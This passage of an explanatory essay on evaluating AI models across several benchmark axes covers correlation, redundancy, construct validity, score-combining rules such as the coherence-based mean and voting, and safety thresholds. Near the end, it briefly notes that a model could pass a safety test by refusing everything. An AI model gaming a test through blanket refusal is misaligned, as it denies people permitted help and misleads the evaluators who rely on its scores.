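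The Claude pattern is mild evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become equally good at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the software advantage had lasted through most generations. The mathematics gap may be closing, however, as the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index. A profile can therefore change between versions, and an average that predicted the slices well for last year's models may not do so for this year's.

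### Comparing models of similar strength

In the invented example, the two tests correlate at 0.95 over all six models but at −1 within each group of three. Nearly all of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the weak models and the strong ones. The three strong models all average 75, so someone choosing among them would have to look at the separate scores.

Real multimodal models show a similar effect. In Yuan and colleagues' MMGist results, scores for expert knowledge and spatial understanding correlate at 0.79 across all 27 models. Among the eleven models that averaged between 45 and 56 points, the correlation is −0.29. Eleven models are too few to establish a negative relation, and part of the drop is arithmetic, because when two models have equal averages, one can score higher in one area only by scoring lower in another. Even so, the 0.79 would mislead a buyer choosing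 among those eleven.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, studied this systematically. They call a dimension redundant if it ranks models in much the same order as the others do. For m dimensions, the redundancy of dimension i is its average correlation with the rest:

redundancy of i = (1/(m − 1)) × Σ corr(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), summed over every other dimension j

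Rᵢ is the ranking of the models on dimension i. Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to MMBench, a test of many visual skills, once with its 50 best models and once with its 50 worst. Most pairs of dimensions correlated above 0.6 among the worst models, and nearly all the dimensions were less redundant among the best. Recognizing celebrities, which depends on knowledge, stayed largely independent of the other dimensions, while judging the emotion of an image overlapped strongly with judging social relations.

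They explain that a weak model which improves at the basics improves at everything, whereas strong models already have the basics and differ in the harder skills. This is plausible, but chance could produce the same pattern. Random error lowers correlations according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that reflects real differences. If two axes measure exactly the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.6, their scores will correlate at only 0.6. Strong models tend to score close together, so chance accounts for a larger share of the differences between them. Before concluding that two axes are independent, a tester should therefore split each axis's test items into random halves and check whether scores on the two halves correlate.

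Rankings are generally easy to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues found that a random half of the questions was enough to recover the ranking on most of 18 multimodal benchmarks, with a correlation above 0.95, but predicting the models' actual scores to a similar standard took more than 90% of the questions. Rankings are easier to reproduce when they cover a wide range of models, as with MMGist's stable ranking. *DatBench* (2026) points out that even uninformative questions can separate one-billion-parameter models from eight-billion-parameter ones. High agreement between two rankings is therefore weak evidence that either axis is unnecessary.

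### Thirteen document tasks in 2026

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models with openly available weights on 23,146 examples in five languages. The 13 tasks include transcribing a page, finding names, answering questions about tables and translating. Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.66 on average. By the earlier formula, a general component therefore accounts for about 69% of the variance, close to the results for text models.

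They then removed the effect of each model's overall quality by computing partial correlations. For tasks x and y and overall quality z, the formula is

r(x,y given z) = (r(x,y) − r(x,z) r(y,z)) / √((1 − r(x,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²))

If two tasks correlate at 0.66 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with overall quality, their partial correlation controlling for overall quality is (0.66 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.06. With the same control, the average correlation between the benchmark's tasks fell to 0.09.

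Gabburo and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the tasks measure separable skills, but a single ability would cause the same drop. If one ability drove all the results and the rest was random error, holding that ability constant would leave the scores unrelated and the partial correlations near zero. A partial correlation near zero therefore shows that whatever remains is specific to each task, but not whether it is skill or noise.

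Two other findings are better evidence for separate skills. Scores on tasks in the same family stayed correlated after the adjustment, which pure noise wouldn't produce. Some models' scores also differ far too much between tasks to be explained by chance. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model built to transcribe documents, scored 81.8 on extracting text, among the best results, but 19.7 on finding names and 32.8 on translation. Each of those tasks has more than 2,000 examples, so random error could explain only a point or two. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the one commercial model in the comparison, ranked seventh overall, but first in translation and twenty-seventh in reproducing a page's structure.

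An axis can be redundant for ranking models and still help predict how well one will work. German was the weakest language for 42 of the 45 models, with an average of 50.6 against 55.7 for English, and the gap between a model's best and worst languages was about as wide for large models as for small ones. A correlation between German and English scores would not show that the German scores are lower. Even if the two languages ranked the models identically, a German company would still want to know that it should expect worse results.

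### What a label such as "reasoning" proves

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its name claims. A separate column headed "reasoning" doesn't establish it, and neither does a low correlation with the other columns. When Zhang and colleagues compared four multimodal mathematics benchmarks using 37 models, MathVista agreed least with the others. This didn't show that it tests a special kind of mathematics, because 30% to 40% of its questions were about ordinary pictures, scientific figures and charts. When they removed these general questions, its agreement with the other three rose considerably, and it rose again when they removed simple puzzles about coloured shapes.

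A question's label can also be correct even though something other than the labeled ability determines the score. *DatBench* sorted existing questions into nine abilities and found that models could answer 72% of those under "General" without the image. In the study by Gabburo and colleagues, the small model dots.ocr got 0.3 out of 100 for finding names because it answers every prompt with a description of the page's layout. Its score reflects a failure to follow instructions, so it can't be used to judge whether the model recognizes names.

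In the same study, a Qwen model wrote the questions and reference answers, and Qwen models scored an average of 7.8 points higher than other models of the same size. The advantage averaged 8.7 points on tasks scored by comparing the answer with a reference, reaching 16 for reproducing a page's structure, but only 2.7 on the two tasks scored without such a comparison. The benchmark's scores for document understanding therefore probably reflect, in part, similarity to Qwen's way of writing. The Qwen model also labeled examples by difficulty, but subject areas where it marked more of them as hard were, if anything, slightly easier for the tested models (a correlation of −0.20).

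Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that apparent general ability is often a stand-in for the number of parameters. Using text benchmarks, Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method. Among the 45 document models, size explained 41% of the variance in average scores and model family explained 85%, so the training recipe seems to matter at least as much.

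A benchmark builder could check whether a label names a real ability by testing that ability in two formats. If spatial understanding is a real ability, scores on multiple-choice questions about where objects are should predict success at fixing overlapping page elements better than they predict scores on multiple-choice questions about history. Training offers another check, because an ability is more clearly separate if a developer can improve it without changing the others. The cross-modal ability in M3IRT needs checks like these too, since its name comes only from its place in the formula.

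### Five ways to combine the axes

A benchmark builder who keeps the axes separate may still have to name an overall winner. Which model wins can depend on the rule used to choose it, as with these three invented models.

| Rule | A: generation 90, edit 90, repair 30 | B: generation 80, edit 70, repair 50 | C: 65 on all three | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 | A |
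| Coherence-based score | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | B |
| Lowest score | 30 | 50 | 65 | C |
| At least 40 on each axis, then the mean | excluded | 66.7 | 65.0 | B |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | A |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because an intelligence can't be general if it fails completely at something essential. Fourati uses the generalized mean,

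M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores), at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. The coherence-based score is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

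½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

For model A, M is 70 at p = 1, 62.4 at p = 0 and 54 at p = −1, and its average over the whole range is 62.3. For model C, M is 65 at every p because the model's scores are all equal.

Fourati applied this to published scores for ten cognitive abilities. GPT-4's score fell from 27% under the ordinary mean to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% to 24%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would double it to about 32%. The result therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary constant whenever a model fails an axis completely, which is the case the measure is meant for. Fourati also notes that the new scores are close to the models' results on two difficult reasoning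 tests. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different scales to match.

Taking the lowest score is simpler, and RefCraft does so within each task, but the lowest score across slices is often low just by chance. If a model's true success rate is 65% on each of twelve slices, with 28 tasks each, its lowest observed score will average about 50%. Adding more slices would lower that average further, even though the model was no worse.

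### Axes as voters

Ranking the models on each axis avoids averaging a compilation rate with a judge's grade, because only the order of the models matters. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed combining such rankings with rules from voting theory, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

Voting has its own paradoxes. In a real example from *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked three models on a set of logic questions by accuracy, by speed and by brevity.

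| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues tried different sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

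A benchmark can avoid circular rankings by ordering models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that they win, but adding a model can then change the order of the others. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3, three tasks in the order 2, 3, 1, and two in the order 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. A fourth model is then added, which loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six. This puts model 2 ahead of model 1 by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17, an error that doesn't affect the outcome), although each task still ranks the original three models as it did before.

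Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, shows why no rule removes the problem in general. Any rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking must have at least one of three faults: it lets a single voter decide everything, ignores unanimous preferences, or lets irrelevant candidates affect the order of two others.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured both benchmarks that use win rates and benchmarks that average scores. Their diversity score is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings are as unrelated as random ones. Their sensitivity score is the largest share of model pairs whose order an irrelevant change can reverse. For win rates, the change is adding weaker models. For averages, it is replacing some of a task's reference answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that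 task without changing their expected order.

The more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the overall ranking was. The correlation between diversity (how much the tasks disagree) and sensitivity (how unstable the ranking is) was 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those that use win rates. Of the benchmarks that average scores, SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and up to 12% of model pairs changed order. OpenLLM, whose tasks are more varied, had a diversity of 0.82, and up to 54% of pairs changed order.

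These figures are worst cases. The sensitivity measure for averages allows up to 99% of a task's reference answers to be randomized, which nearly removes the task. Randomizing answers also acts like changing the task's weight, which is irrelevant only to someone with no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. When at least half of the answers stayed intact, 13% of OpenLLM's model pairs still switched order.

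When a benchmark's axes rank models similarly, almost any rule for combining the scores gives the same overall ranking, and the separate scores add little for someone who only wants a ranking. The separate scores are informative when the axes disagree, but the overall ranking then depends on the rule. Developers may exploit that dependence. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses training on a benchmark's own datasets as a way of manipulating the overall ranking, with a separate cost for each task.

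Some patterns of disagreement between measures are harmless, though. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works well if the models can be ordered along one line, say from fastest to most accurate, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its top-ranked model. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. A benchmark builder can test for this pattern before choosing a rule for combining the measures.

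### Thresholds for safety and fairness

VHELM, a 2024 benchmark suite for models that take images, reports nine aspects of performance, including bias, fairness, toxicity and safety as well as abilities such as perception and reasoning. If these were averaged with equal weights, a model could offset a 36-point loss on safety by gaining 4.5 points on each of the other eight. Few hospitals or schools would accept that exchange, because better reasoning doesn't help someone harmed by an unsafe answer. Ranks are no better, because they don't show whether the safest model is safe enough.

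A minimum threshold expresses this more directly. The buyer first excludes every model below the threshold and then compares the rest on ability. For fairness, the threshold should apply to the group the model serves worst or to the gap between groups. The face classifier that Burnell and colleagues describe would pass an overall requirement of 85% even though it makes many errors on women with darker skin.

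Two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of a safety threshold, so the margin of error matters most for models close to it. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a harmful answer less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure. Testers also need to measure whether the model still helps with harmless requests, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. ImpactBench has separate criteria for helpful behaviour and for avoiding harm, which make this check possible in text conversations.
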